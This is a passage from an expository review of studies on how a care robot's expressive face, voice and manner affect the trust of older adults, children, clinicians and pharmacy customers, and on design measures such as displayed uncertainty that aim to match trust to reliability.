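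Participants trusted the accurate robot more, both for entertainment and for mental exercises. Their trust was therefore well calibrated, which shows that healthy older adults can tell a good robot from a bad one when they see the two side by side. However, very few care robots are used alongside another robot that would reveal their errors.

The researchers then asked each person to choose one of the robots to lead a breathing exercise. Thirteen chose the accurate robot and ten the error-prone one. Five of those ten said they trusted their choice more than the other robot, for reasons related to its failings. One chose it "because he gets it wrong sometimes", one felt protective towards it, and one found the accurate robot patronising. Three of the five also thought it was the more intelligent robot. Like the kitchen robot that looked sad after dropping an egg, it seems to have gained social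 trust from its mistakes. That does little harm in a breathing exercise, which both robots led equally well, but affection would be a poor reason to let a robot choose someone's medication.

Before and after the session, participants rated how willing they would be to use robots for various purposes in the next few weeks. The most troubling result is that their willingness to use robots for medicines rose significantly, although neither robot had done anything with medicines and one had been getting simple questions wrong. Willingness also rose for help with physical health, but it did not change significantly for entertainment, which the robots had provided. Among people who continued with the accurate robot, those who trusted it most with their mental well-being were also the most willing to use robots for medicines, with a correlation of 0.89.

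Giorgi and colleagues see this as a promising sign that good experiences in one area can build acceptance in others. It could equally be how overtrust begins, since skill at word games is almost no evidence of skill at handling prescriptions, because a robot can use entirely different software for the two. But participants may be willing to try a robot without believing it will work, and the researchers did not ask how often they expected a robot to get a prescription right. The study also had no comparison group that spent the afternoon without robots. Sixteen of the 23 participants had taken part in the team's earlier studies or focus groups, and people who return are likely to be fond of robots.

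### Age, inexperience or memory

These experiments leave it uncertain whether age itself makes the difference. The best evidence that a human-like manner affects older and younger people alike comes from chatbots. Cohn and colleagues showed 1,485 American adults aged 18 to 77 a simulated chatbot's answers to everyday questions, including whether it was safe to combine two medicines. Some people only read the answers, and others also heard a human-like voice read them aloud. The voice made the answers seem more accurate, and the effect was equal across four generations. The youngest generation trusted the chatbot least, with or without the voice.

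That is a direct effect on competence trust, and the sample was large enough that a big difference between age groups would probably have shown up. It suggests that older people may start out more trusting than the youngest adults but respond no more strongly to humanlike cues. However, everyone in the sample had used voice technology before, and nobody was older than 77, whereas most participants in Wald and colleagues' feeding experiment were in their eighties.

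Inexperience could explain much of the apparent effect of age. None of the older adults in Wald and colleagues' study had used a robot, compared with half of the younger adults. If inexperience is the cause, the problem should shrink as robots become familiar, and a few weeks of practice might help now, whereas if age is the cause, today's confident 40-year-olds will become more vulnerable as they grow old. Zhong and Ma's results favour inexperience, since friendly wording raised trust most among people who had never used a digital device, but that group had only eleven people.

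Researchers could separate the effects of age and experience with robots by comparing older people who have lived with a robot for months with older people who have never encountered one, then doing the same with younger adults. They could recruit the experienced older group from ElliQ owners. But people born in 1940 may differ from people born in 1960 for reasons other than ageing, so researchers would have to follow the same people for years to see how trust changes as they grow older.

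These experiments provide little evidence about older adults with dementia. The researchers in Taiwan admitted only people with normal cognitive function, and Giorgi and colleagues excluded anyone with a known history of cognitive decline from their word game. That was reasonable, because people with dementia may not be able to give informed consent or answer a long questionnaire. But it means the results come from the older people best able to catch a robot's mistakes.

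Memory loss could cause overtrust even in a careful user. Suppose that a woman checks every pill against its label and catches nine in ten of the errors made by the invented reminder robot, which names the wrong pill 2 times in 100. She remembers each mistake for only a week, in which the robot announces 14 doses. The chance that she has caught no mistakes in the past week is:

(1 − 0.02 × 0.9)^14 ≈ 0.78

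The user catches about 13 errors a year, but on more than three-quarters of days she would remember none of them and would have good reason to think the robot never makes mistakes. Showing her the robot's past errors would help only if she saw them each time she took a pill.

Dementia could also lead people to mistake a robot for a human. Some of the people Hille and colleagues interviewed expected care home residents to be at particular risk of making this mistake with an android. One of the professionals thought this would be the "lesser evil" if the robot put lonely people in touch with a real person. None of the participants had made the mistake themselves, so these are opinions about other people. A resident who believes a nurse is speaking would have good reason to follow instructions without checking them, because nurses are usually right.

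For many people with dementia, a relative or care worker checks whether the robot is doing its job. The review of smart home technologies found that carers often had to understand a device on the older person's behalf. The carer's trust in the robot therefore also has to match how reliable it is, but the carer usually sees much less of the robot. A daughter who visits on Sunday afternoons may hear it speak kindly to her father for three hours and announce only one dose of medication.

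## Children

Robots already work with children in hospital rooms, daycare centres and schools. Children know less than adults, so they are less able to check a robot's answers, and they are used to learning from anyone who seems knowledgeable. Before robots were involved, psychologists studying how children decide whom to believe had developed a test that researchers could also use with robots.

### A test of whom a child believes

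In a selective trust test, a child watches two informants, one accurate and one not, and chooses between them when they disagree about something new. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a version with two robots that differed only in colour. In a video, a woman asked them to name familiar things such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear, and one robot got every name right and the other none. The child then saw strange objects, including blobby plastic ones. Each robot offered a made-up name, such as "gobi" or "danu", and the child said which was right.

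The words are invented, so the child can't know the answer, and the child has no reason to prefer purple to orange. The robots' past accuracy is the only useful guide, so a child who sides with the accurate one shows competence trust. The researcher can ask separately which robot the child likes.

Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a human and a robot. The children tended to accept new words from whichever of the two had named familiar objects correctly. But they strongly preferred the robot as a social partner, and its mistakes did not necessarily put them off. Children could therefore like the robot without trusting its competence, which counts against a strong halo effect. However, when both the human and the robot had been accurate, the children tended to favour the robot's words, so liking may still influence whom a child believes when there is no other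 reason to choose between them.

The test is also much easier than real life, because one informant is always right and the other always wrong. A robot that makes 2 mistakes in 100, like the invented pill reminder, would name all four familiar objects correctly about 92% of the time (0.98^4). Passing the test doesn't show that a child would notice such a robot's mistakes.

### When a robot names things wrongly

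Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019), in *What? That's Not a Chair!*, tested 17 children aged 3 to 5 with two NAO robots at a Canadian daycare centre. One robot named familiar objects correctly, and the other made mistakes such as calling a car a book. Each robot then used the same invented word, such as "ferber", for a different object, and the experimenter asked the child for the ferber. Children handed over the object the accurate robot had named 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

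In a harder round, both robots called their objects a "gilly", and the experimenter asked for a "cheena". A child who trusts the accurate robot should conclude that its object is the gilly and the other is the cheena. The children showed no reliable preference for either object. The two robots looked and sounded alike, and the children may have forgotten which was which.

Geiskkovitch and colleagues also tested whether children would obey the robots. At clean-up time, each robot told the child to put a basket of toys on a different sheet of coloured paper. The robots' earlier mistakes did not significantly affect which instruction the children followed. In the second of two rounds, 12 or 13 of the 17 children chose the place named by the robot that had made the mistakes (the published percentages and test result imply counts that differ by one child). Giving instructions is closer to a care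 robot's job than naming objects is, but the basket had no correct place, so the children had little reason to think about accuracy and their choice is only weak evidence of overtrust.

### What twenty studies add up to

In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) combined 52 effects from 20 studies. Twenty concerned social trust, 19 competence trust and 13 liking or friendship. Their main analysis compared more human-like versions of an informant with more robot-like ones. They measured the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

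Human-like features had no significant overall effect on competence trust when the researchers analysed it alone (d = 0.17, confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). When they analysed it together with social trust, the effect on competence trust was negative and significant (d = −0.26). They call this tentative evidence that human-like features lower children's competence trust.

"Human-like" here covers livelier behaviour, a different body and even a real person in place of the robot. It also covers making mistakes, because adults tend to see faulty robots as more human. The table lists these separately and marks statistically significant results with an asterisk.

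| More human-like feature | Evidence on competence trust | Competence trust alone | Analysed with social trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 3 effects, 1 study | −0.31 | −0.31* |
| Body | 4 effects, 2 studies | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Making errors | 3 effects, 2 studies | +1.80* | +0.20 |
| A human instead of a robot | 2 effects, 2 studies | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| All features | 12 effects, 6 studies | +0.17 | −0.26* |

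Only the rows for errors and the total change between the two analyses. The surprising result that errors raise trust in a robot's competence rests on three effects from two experiments. One is Geiskkovitch and colleagues' study of 17 children. In the other, 171 participants aged 6 to 17 played a game at an Austrian shopping centre, during which a robot gave a hint.

Neither experiment seems to support the result. Stower and colleagues themselves report that the robot in the shopping centre lost credibility when its hint was wrong, and that Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no consistent differences, so one of the effects may have gone into the analysis with its sign reversed. The test statistics also imply that the joint analysis left out one effect it should have included, and the table's figures fit if that effect came from the shopping centre. If so, a single number changed the overall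 result from positive to negative.

There is even less evidence on expressiveness. Only one study in the meta-analysis measured how a robot's behaviour affected competence trust, so the positive and negative averages are both weak evidence about whether a smile or a kind voice misleads children.

Most of the experiments were also too small. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For an effect of 0.17, Stower and colleagues calculated that a typical experiment comparing separate groups had a power of 11%, so it would miss the effect about eight times out of nine. The number of children needed in each group is roughly:

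15.7 ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ 0.168² ≈ 556

The exact calculation gives 558. Halving the effect would quadruple the number needed. An effect of 0.17 is small, since a child who met the more human-like version would have only about a 55% chance of trusting it more than a child who met the other version did. A small study that finds a significant effect will usually exaggerate it, which is another reason to distrust the 1.80 for errors.

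### Happy faces and likeable robots

In one experiment on expression alone, 129 children looked at Furhat, the robotic head with a projected face, for a few seconds at a time. The face was male-like or female-like and showed happiness or anger at different strengths. None of these differences directly affected how much the children trusted the robot. Children who found it likeable and competent trusted it more, so an expression could still raise trust indirectly by making the robot more likeable.

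The robot's angry face did not reduce children's trust, which is surprising because adults in Song and Luximon's picture experiment trusted a robot with a downturned mouth less. But the children saw Furhat only briefly and didn't have to rely on it for anything. Stower and colleagues cite an experiment with 18 children aged 8 and 9 in which a NAO that showed emotion scored lower on social trust than one that didn't. With so few children, this could be chance, but it does not support the idea that children automatically confide in an expressive robot.

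In *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!*, Calvo-Barajas, Elgarf and colleagues (2021) had 69 children aged 7 to 9 play a collaborative game with a robot called EMYS. Children who found the robot more likeable and competent said they trusted it more, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions. Ranking the children's reliance on the robot by questionnaire alone would have given the wrong order. Perhaps children who enjoyed the game were more confident about making their own choices.

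### After the robot gets something wrong

Researchers have also tested whether children trust a robot less after it makes a mistake. In one study, a NAO robot made a mistake during a computational thinking task with 72 children aged 7 to 10. The mistake had no detectable effect on the children's social trust, competence trust or liking of the robot, on whether they followed its recommendations, or on their task performance. But if half the children met the faulty robot, the study could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, so a moderate loss of trust could have gone undetected.

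*Calling for Backup* (Parreira, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more obvious failure. At schools in Portugal, 59 children aged 8 to 10 talked to a simple robot called Simon, which a hidden researcher controlled. Afterwards, they had to ask Simon to call the researcher back into the room. It answered "Sorry I do not understand" three times before it agreed.

The children's ratings of the robot did not change significantly, even on how well it knew how to talk with them, but their behaviour did. They repeated or simplified the request, spoke more slowly and sometimes added "please". Their confusion turned to frustration, and more and more of them looked for the researcher or stopped talking to the robot. Adults in an earlier version of the experiment had mostly kept trying to solve the problem on their own.

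The children judged the robot accurately enough to look for better help, but their ratings didn't reflect this, perhaps partly because Simon had done what they asked by the time they filled in the second questionnaire. Its failure was obvious because it told them that it hadn't understood. A robot that confidently gives the wrong instruction provides no such signal to find an adult.

*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the clearest evidence that a robot's manner after an error affects children. In the study, 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played an online word-guessing game with a partner on video, either a NAO robot or a young woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for a strange object, and the player then chose one. The partner was right in the first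 four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each wrong answer, the partner either admitted a mistake, admitted it and apologised, or gloated that the wrong name had been given on purpose.

Older children trusted their partners less than younger children and adults did, and became even more sceptical after the errors. They kept trusting the robot for longer when it apologised, but an apology from the woman did not have this effect.

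The apologising robot was wrong in every remaining round, so the older children's extra trust was more than its reliability justified. Their trust was still reasonable given the evidence they had. Going into the last round, the robot had still been right four times out of seven, and a child who rejected its suggestion had to guess between two other names. To do better, the child had to notice that the robot had changed, and the apology may have made that harder. A sick child could face the same problem with a robot that works well for weeks and then develops a fault, such as an out-of-date treatment plan.

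### Agreeing with robots out loud

Children may also go along with a robot without believing it. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested this with a version of Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers to fit in with a group. The task is to say which of three lines is as long as a fourth. Twenty-one children aged 7 to 9 did this alone, and another 22 did it at a table with three NAO robots that answered before them. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all three robots gave the same wrong answer.

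In the rounds when the robots were wrong, children who sat with them were less accurate than children who worked alone. Of their wrong answers, 74% matched the robots' answer. Guessing between the two wrong lines would have produced a match about half the time. In the other six rounds, when the robots were right, the two groups did about equally well, so distraction alone does not explain the errors. Adults in a parallel experiment gave in to a group of people but not to the robots.

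The 74% is a share of the children's wrong answers, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the children followed the robots. The researchers had no group of children answering alongside other children, so they can't say whether robots exert more or less pressure than classmates do. They acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots in.

Vollmer and colleagues did not vary how expressive the robots were, although they programmed them to look at the child occasionally to add pressure. Because the right answer was easy to see, the children probably conformed to avoid standing out, not because they thought the robots had better eyesight. If so, they relied on the robots without trusting them. This could matter in care if a robot said "that didn't hurt, did it?" and a child in pain agreed.

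*Does your robot know?* (2021) describes a pilot study in which researchers asked a distrustful child about following the robot's advice. The child answered, "if the robot says so, it must be true". A single remark proves little, but it suggests that a child can dislike or doubt a robot as a companion and still accept what it says as fact.

### What changes with age

Preschoolers seem to pay more attention to accuracy as they grow older. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) report in a conference abstract, *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, that three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot, although it showed few signs of having a mind of its own.

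The youngest children may also be more forgiving of people than of machines. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, Li and Yow (2024) studied 120 children in Singapore aged 3 to 5. Each child watched a robot or an adult name familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly, and then heard the same informant name new ones. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the younger children were more likely to accept new information from an inaccurate human than from an inaccurate robot.

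In Li and Yow's study, the younger children were better calibrated about the faulty robot than about the faulty adult. If they give people the benefit of the doubt, they might do the same for a robot that seems more like a person, and expressiveness could then do the most harm at the youngest ages. This is a guess, because the study compared a robot with a human, not a plain robot with an expressive one.

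Flanagan and colleagues' results suggest that scepticism keeps growing until about age 7, yet Vollmer and colleagues' slightly older participants still gave in to robots. These findings are compatible because Flanagan's experiment tested whose information children used, while Vollmer's tested what they would say in front of a group. Stower and colleagues found that younger children trusted robots' competence very slightly more, but suspect the difference was due to chance. No single experiment here followed children from preschool to age 10, so differences between the robots and tasks could explain some of the apparent changes with age.

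### Children who are ill

Stower and colleagues left out studies of children with diabetes, cerebral palsy or autism. They reasoned that diabetes causes anxiety, stress and discomfort, and that a hospital is a very different setting from a school or laboratory. The exclusion made the studies easier to compare, but their averages do not cover the children most likely to depend on a care robot. The other experiments described here recruited children through schools, daycare centres or research databases, not hospital wards.

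An ill child may trust a robot more or less than a healthy child would. Nurses and parents may present the robot as part of the treatment, which would lend it their authority, and a tired or frightened child may have less energy to question it. But a child who has had diabetes for years may know more about her own insulin than most adults do, and could catch errors that a healthy child would miss. The experiments with invented words are designed to exclude that kind of knowledge.

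Trusting a robot too little can also hurt a sick child. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that a hospital robot that makes a mistake during a game might lose a child's trust, and that the child might then ignore its instruction not to jump out of bed. They didn't test this, and their own clean-up task gives some reason to doubt it, since children still followed a robot's instructions after it had made errors. But because of this possible risk, making children more sceptical of robots in general would not be a safe solution to overtrust. Telling a child that the robot has no feelings would not be a safe solution either, because it doesn't tell her how often the robot is wrong.

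The research also covers little long-term use. The sessions in Stower and colleagues' meta-analysis lasted between 4 and 60 minutes, and only two of the 20 studies involved repeated meetings over a longer period. In both, children's view of the robot stayed positive or improved. A child managing a long-term illness might use a robot every day for months, long enough to become fond of it and stop asking an adult whether it is right. The children in Portugal looked for the researcher less than a minute after the robot began to fail, but they knew that it was not working and that an adult was nearby.

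## Patients and clinical staff

Nurses, doctors and pharmacists are better placed than most people to notice a care robot's mistakes, and they decide how long a patient spends alone with it. If a robot's expressive face or voice leads staff to overestimate its reliability, their patients lose a safeguard against those mistakes. Researchers have rarely tested whether this happens, and almost never during ordinary clinical work.

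### Three studies in eleven years

Müller, Islertas and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, searched three databases for studies published from 2015 to 2025 in which health professionals interacted with a real robot and researchers assessed their trust in it. Only three studies qualified. The criteria excluded studies of patients alone, and other studies often measured trust only indirectly. For example, one team inferred how far staff trusted a temperature-screening robot from how safe they felt near it.

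Of the three, only Leoste, Lubi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing Care*, observed a robot in daily use. For two weeks, a Temi robot guided visitors, delivered small items and patrolled corridors at a nursing clinic in Tallinn. Before the trial, 11 of 20 staff (55%) called it trustworthy; afterwards, 3 of the 5 who remained did (60%). Müller and colleagues report this as a rise in trust, but one different answer among the five would have changed the second figure to 40% or 80%. Leoste and colleagues suspect that some of the 15 people who dropped out had lost interest, so those who stayed may have been the most enthusiastic.

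The robot took no part in treatment and gave no medical advice, so staff could trust it without much risk to patients. Before the trial, six of the 20 saw it as somewhat human-like. All five who answered afterwards called it a machine. That fits Heyselaar's suggestion that people respond socially to technology mainly while it is new, though five answers are too few to confirm it.

The study most relevant to expressiveness used Miroki, a robot designed to carry things and interact socially. Vallée and colleagues had thirty health professionals meet the robot, which a hidden operator controlled, in a scenario about helping older people drink enough. They introduced it either as a machine or as a character called Miroki, and varied how expressive it was. According to Müller and colleagues, introducing it as a character and making it more expressive both raised trust on a questionnaire. Interviews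 showed the same trend, but it was not significant.

*Designing trustful and empowering human-robot interactions using a living lab approach* (2024), an earlier abstract by Vallée and Aubergé, is more cautious. It reports only that the version of the robot that was both expressive and introduced as a character "seems" to inspire more trust. Neither account separates trust in the robot's competence from social trust, or compares trust with how well the robot worked.

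Müller and colleagues nevertheless list highly expressive faces among the features that humanoid robots need to win staff's trust. They cite evidence that clinicians often trust automated systems too little. If so, an expressive robot might correct that undertrust, but only one of the three teams varied how well the robot did its work.

### Clinicians who receive bad advice

In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether clinicians follow a robot when it is wrong. The full article covers 24 doctors and nurses, though Müller and colleagues count 17, from an early report. Each participant ran a simulated labour ward for four ten-minute rounds, assigning nurses and rooms to patients. A NAO robot gave advice in two rounds, and a computer with the same synthetic voice gave it in the other two. Each adviser gave good suggestions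 in one round and bad ones in the other.

The good suggestions came from software that had learned from more than 3,000 decisions by experienced nurses. For the bad ones, the researchers made the software recommend the choice it ranked lowest, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who was already busy.

| Adviser | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
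| Robot | 188 of 208 (90%) | 26 of 204 (13%) | 78 points |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (87%) | 21 of 214 (10%) | 77 points |

The clinicians told good advice from bad about equally well with either adviser. For the Indian community health workers who used chatbots, the difference between good and bad advice was only 26 points. The clinicians probably did better partly because advice about the ward was easier to check. Some bad suggestions were impossible, such as sending a patient to an occupied room, and the clinicians could see the state of the ward for themselves. A nurse who hears a plausible but wrong dose can't check it by looking around the ward.

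The small gap in accepting bad advice, 13% against 10%, could be due to chance. The robot's true effect could be anywhere from lowering acceptance of bad advice by about 3 percentage points to raising it by about 9. Even that range is too narrow, because it was calculated as if each decision were independent, when the same 24 people made them all.

Trust ratings followed the quality of the advice, averaging 5.17 out of 7 after good rounds and 3.22 after bad ones. Overall, they were nearly the same for the robot (4.22) and the computer (4.16). The clinicians found the robot more sociable and better company but did not trust it more, and the same was true of the people who preferred the blood-pressure robot with a human-like face: they did not trust that version more either.

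Gombolay and colleagues also argue that the robot helped people adjust when the quality of advice changed. Clinicians who had just had two rounds of good advice accepted 17.6% of the computer's bad suggestions, compared with 6.7% among those who had received bad advice from the start. For the robot, the figures were 16.0% and 9.6%. Only the computer's increase was statistically significant, and only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the test they used for their main comparisons. On the usual two-sided test, its p-value is about 0.07. Even a significant increase for the computer alone would not show that the computer and the robot differ, as with Wald and colleagues' two age groups. People may simply become less cautious after a run of good advice from either adviser, as Ullrich and colleagues' participants did with the cat-feeding robot.

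This is the best evidence that professionals can resist a robot's bad advice, but it comes from a simulation and is of little use for judging the effect of expressiveness. NAO gestured as it spoke, but its face cannot move, and the researchers compared it with a computer rather than a less expressive robot.

### What caregivers make of a human-like robot

In *Caregivers’ attitudes toward potential robot coworkers in elder care*, Erebak and Turgut (2018) studied a larger group but used only pictures. They showed each of 102 caregivers at a nursing home in Istanbul either a humanoid robot or an android that looked much more like a woman. Average trust was 3.32 out of 6 for the humanoid and 3.13 for the android, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on these figures, the android is unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about 0.14 points.

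A more human appearance therefore does little to increase caregivers' trust, at least in a photograph. But both robots had a human shape and a face, so the result does not show how caregivers would respond to a plain, box-shaped robot. The result also does not contradict the Miroki study, because the robot in that study moved and changed its expression.

Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020), in *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, compared a human-like robot with a technical-looking one. They surveyed 228 members of the public in Germany, aged 35 on average, and showed each person both designs in either a factory or a care setting. Neither setting nor design affected trust alone, but their combination did. People trusted the technical-looking robot in the factory most, which supports the idea that people value a machine-like look for some tasks and not for others.

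In the care setting, people described the human-like robot more favourably. On scales from 0 to 5 between pairs of opposite words, a human-like design moved the average rating 1.46 points towards "warmhearted" but only 0.14 points towards "reliable", so any halo effect was small. Most participants had no current caring duties, and they were imagining the robot.

### Robots that advise people about medicines

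Rosenberg, Andtfolk and colleagues (2024), in *Social robots counselling in community pharmacies*, asked eight pharmacists in Finland to pose as customers and request emergency contraception from Furhat, a robotic head. Two such drugs are sold there, and they work for different lengths of time after sex, so a robot that misheard "four days" could do real harm by recommending the wrong one. One pharmacist said afterwards, "I don't know how the robot took my answer".

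The pharmacists could check what the robot said against their professional knowledge, and their main worry about its content was that it might leave something out. One thought it had said nothing inaccurate but might not have given all the information. A customer would find an omission very hard to notice. The robot also spoke too fast for customers to remember everything, and the pharmacists couldn't interrupt it with a question.

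Furhat's face had mixed effects. Some people found the robot more human-like and trustworthy than they had expected, while others were so nervous or so absorbed by its appearance that they struggled to concentrate on what it said. A striking face could make people miss a robot's mistakes even if it doesn't make them trust the robot more.

Hägglund, Andtfolk and colleagues (2024), in *Do you wanna dance?*, developed a similar Furhat adviser with young adults, who are closer to its likely customers. They interviewed six people and, according to Zawieska, Obaid and Johal (2025), in *Towards HRI of everyday life*, identified six influences on whether someone initially trusts the robot:

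- where the robot is in relation to the person
- how independent it seems
- the boundaries of the interaction
- feelings of shame
- eye gaze
- how well the conversation fits together

The list does not include the robot's accuracy, which a customer can hardly judge at a first meeting. It comes from only a few interviews, so its ideas still need testing, but it suggests that people may come to trust a medicines adviser before they have any evidence that it is reliable.

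Shame could make misplaced trust in a robot harder to correct. The pharmacists in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought a robot would suit customers who feared being judged, especially in small towns where everyone knows the pharmacist. Those customers may get advice they would otherwise have avoided, but they are also the least likely to ask a pharmacist whether the robot was right.

Both teams collected opinions and experiences, so their findings cannot show how often the robot gave bad advice or how many customers would have been harmed by following it.

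### A clinician behind the robot's face

Lima, Wairagkar and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic Telemedicine for Mental Health*, used a robot consisting of a simple animated face on a tablet. A clinician in another room spoke through it and chose its expressions. At a clinic in Chennai, India, a 67-year-old man with mild dementia had three half-hour sessions with the robot, talking about newspaper articles and listening to music.

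The man stayed engaged for about 10 minutes in the first session and 18 in the third, although his average attention score fell from 7 out of 7 to 5. Lima and colleagues did not measure trust, and one person's sessions could not support a general conclusion. In tests in the United Kingdom, conversational software, rather than a clinician, controlled the same face. A patient at another clinic who learned to trust the robot while a clinician was speaking could carry that trust over to the software, because the face would be the same.

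The difference between looking concerned and being able to help could matter a great deal in mental health care. Lima and colleagues cite research, from 2021 or earlier, in which conversational assistants responded inconsistently even to statements such as "I want to commit suicide". Assistants have improved greatly since then, but a robot's concerned expression would still be no evidence that its software could handle a crisis.

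Patients may also misread the robot's expressions. Fifteen mostly young adults in the United Kingdom correctly identified each of its eight expressions at least 73% of the time. Among 40 older people in Chennai, 14 of whom had dementia, the rates ranged from 14% to 62%. The two groups differed in age, culture and experience with digital faces, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Within the Chennai group, healthy participants recognised the happy face about twice as often as those with dementia, so designers cannot assume that patients with dementia will recognise a smile meant to reassure them.

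### How staff trust reaches patients

Within the limits of medical-device law, staff decide which jobs a robot does and how closely to supervise it. Erebak and Turgut found that caregivers who trusted robots more also preferred to hand over more work to them, including making decisions (a correlation of 0.29) and carrying them out (0.33). These correlations are modest and based on questionnaire answers, but they suggest how overtrust among staff could lead to less supervision.

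Patients may also treat a robot's presence in a clinic as an endorsement. A pharmacist in Rosenberg and colleagues' study said that she would trust a robot in a pharmacy more than one in a grocery store, because people trust pharmacies. Rosenberg and colleagues call this conferred trust, meaning trust based on someone's position rather than on experience with them. It is reasonable only if the pharmacy has tested the robot and monitors its mistakes.

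An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects could combine. A ward robot names the wrong tablet 20 times in 1,000 doses. The nurse and the patient each check half the doses, and a check catches 90% of errors, so each of them catches 45%. If they check independently, the share of errors that gets past both is:

(1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.30

That is about 6 errors. If the robot's manner leads the nurse to check only a fifth of the doses, she catches 18% of the errors, and about 9 get through. If the patient sees that she has relaxed and does the same, about 13 get through. The patient relaxes because he assumes the nurse knows the robot's record, not because anything has charmed him.

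*Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* describes nurses who formed their views of robots before using them routinely, mostly from demonstrations, conversations with colleagues and imagining how they would use them. A demonstration shows staff a robot's manner clearly but gives them even less information about its error rate than a few good weeks of home use would.

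## Designing robots whose manner matches their reliability

The maker of a care robot can find out how often it makes mistakes, which most nurses and users cannot, and can design its manner to match. Designers can tone down the robot's face or voice, or make it signal uncertainty, prompt people who have stopped checking, or speak plainly about medicines. They can also add a check that works regardless of how much the user trusts the robot. Researchers have tested some of these measures far more than others, and have seldom tested them on care robots.

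### Limiting expressiveness to what the robot can back up

Users infer abilities from a robot's manner. A worried look suggests that the robot has understood the problem, and a fluent answer suggests that it has accurate information. Designers can consider what users would infer from each of the robot's expressions and remove those that imply abilities it lacks. Aroyo and colleagues argue that designers should also counteract unintended human-likeness.

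In *A case study in designing trustworthy interactions*, Zhong, Fraile and colleagues (2023) showed mothers online videos of Pepper screening a patient for depression around childbirth. In one version, the robot avoided any hint that it had thoughts or feelings and credited its actions to the medical team. In the other, it spoke more naturally, as a member of that team. The wording made no significant difference to how participants saw the robot or how well it did its job. Toning down the language seems to do little harm, but the experiment gave no evidence that it reduces trust. Pepper's body was the same in both versions, and watching a video carried no risk for participants.

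Removing all warmth from care robots would be a mistake, because people who dislike a robot may stop using it. Zhong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which human-like features generally made robots more likeable and better accepted. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) describes both dangers, misuse through overtrust and disuse through distrust.

Suppose a man forgets 1 dose in 10, or 73 a year, and a reminder robot cuts this to 1 in 50, or about 15. If he finds the robot cold and unplugs it, he will miss about 58 more doses a year. In the invented pill-reminder example, the user who is charmed by her robot checks only a fifth of her doses and takes about 12 wrong pills a year. Which of them is worse off depends on the medicine, since missing a cholesterol tablet usually does little harm, while doubling a blood thinner can be dangerous. The evidence for a halo effect is weak, so it seems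 reasonable to let a robot chat cheerfully about grandchildren but restrict the cues that make its answers sound certain.

### Showing doubt

A robot can also signal which of its answers deserve less trust. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, tested this with 40 Swedish high-school students, who discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a Furhat robot. To seem uncertain, the robot spoke 10% more slowly, paused, tilted its head, half closed its eyes and said things like "I might be wrong". To seem certain, it spoke 10% faster, smiled openly, widened its eyes and nodded.

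When students first disagreed with the robot, they then deferred to it in 17 of 18 cases (94%) if it seemed certain, 19 of 23 (83%) if it seemed neutral and 10 of 14 (71%) if it seemed uncertain. In the researchers' statistical model, which adjusted for ability and difficulty, the difference between certain and uncertain was clear (p = 0.001), but a simple comparison of the counts gives a p-value of about 0.14.

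The robot's answers were correct in every trial where its displayed certainty varied, so its doubtful manner led students to reject correct answers more often. This is evidence that people respond to displayed doubt, but not that it helps them judge when the robot is right. The robot also showed certainty with an open smile, wide eyes and nodding, which designers commonly use to make robots seem friendly, so a robot that always looks friendly may also look sure of itself.

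To improve calibration, a system's expressions of doubt have to accompany its wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a test of this with an AI system. When the researchers hedged only the wrong answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct answers barely changed. When the system chose which answers to hedge using its own estimate of its uncertainty, only 69% of the hedged answers were wrong. Acceptance of the errors it hedged fell less, from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance. Acceptance of correct answers that it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%.

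This problem is harder for reliable robots because they make so few errors. The invented pill reminder makes 14.6 errors in a year's 730 doses. If it hedged on half of those errors and on 5% of its 715 correct announcements, it would give about 7 useful hedges a year and 36 false alarms. A user could reasonably learn to ignore hedges that were unnecessary five times in six. For 69% of its hedges to fall on errors, as in the experiment, the robot would have to hedge on fewer than 1 in 200 of its correct announcements.

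Ayoub, Kerr and Villing note in *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that robots can't always detect their own mistakes and may need human input to do so. If someone has typed the wrong tablet into the schedule, the robot will read it out without any sign of doubt.

The form of the cue matters too. In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) had 36 people pack pill boxes with a robot arm after a supposed factory mishap. For each box, the robot indicated how confident it was that the pills were sound, and the participant either approved it for shipping or sent it for more testing. Half the participants saw the robot's confidence as a grid of pill-box icons on a small screen on the arm. For the others, the arm hovered over a doubtful box for up to six seconds and then moved it more slowly.

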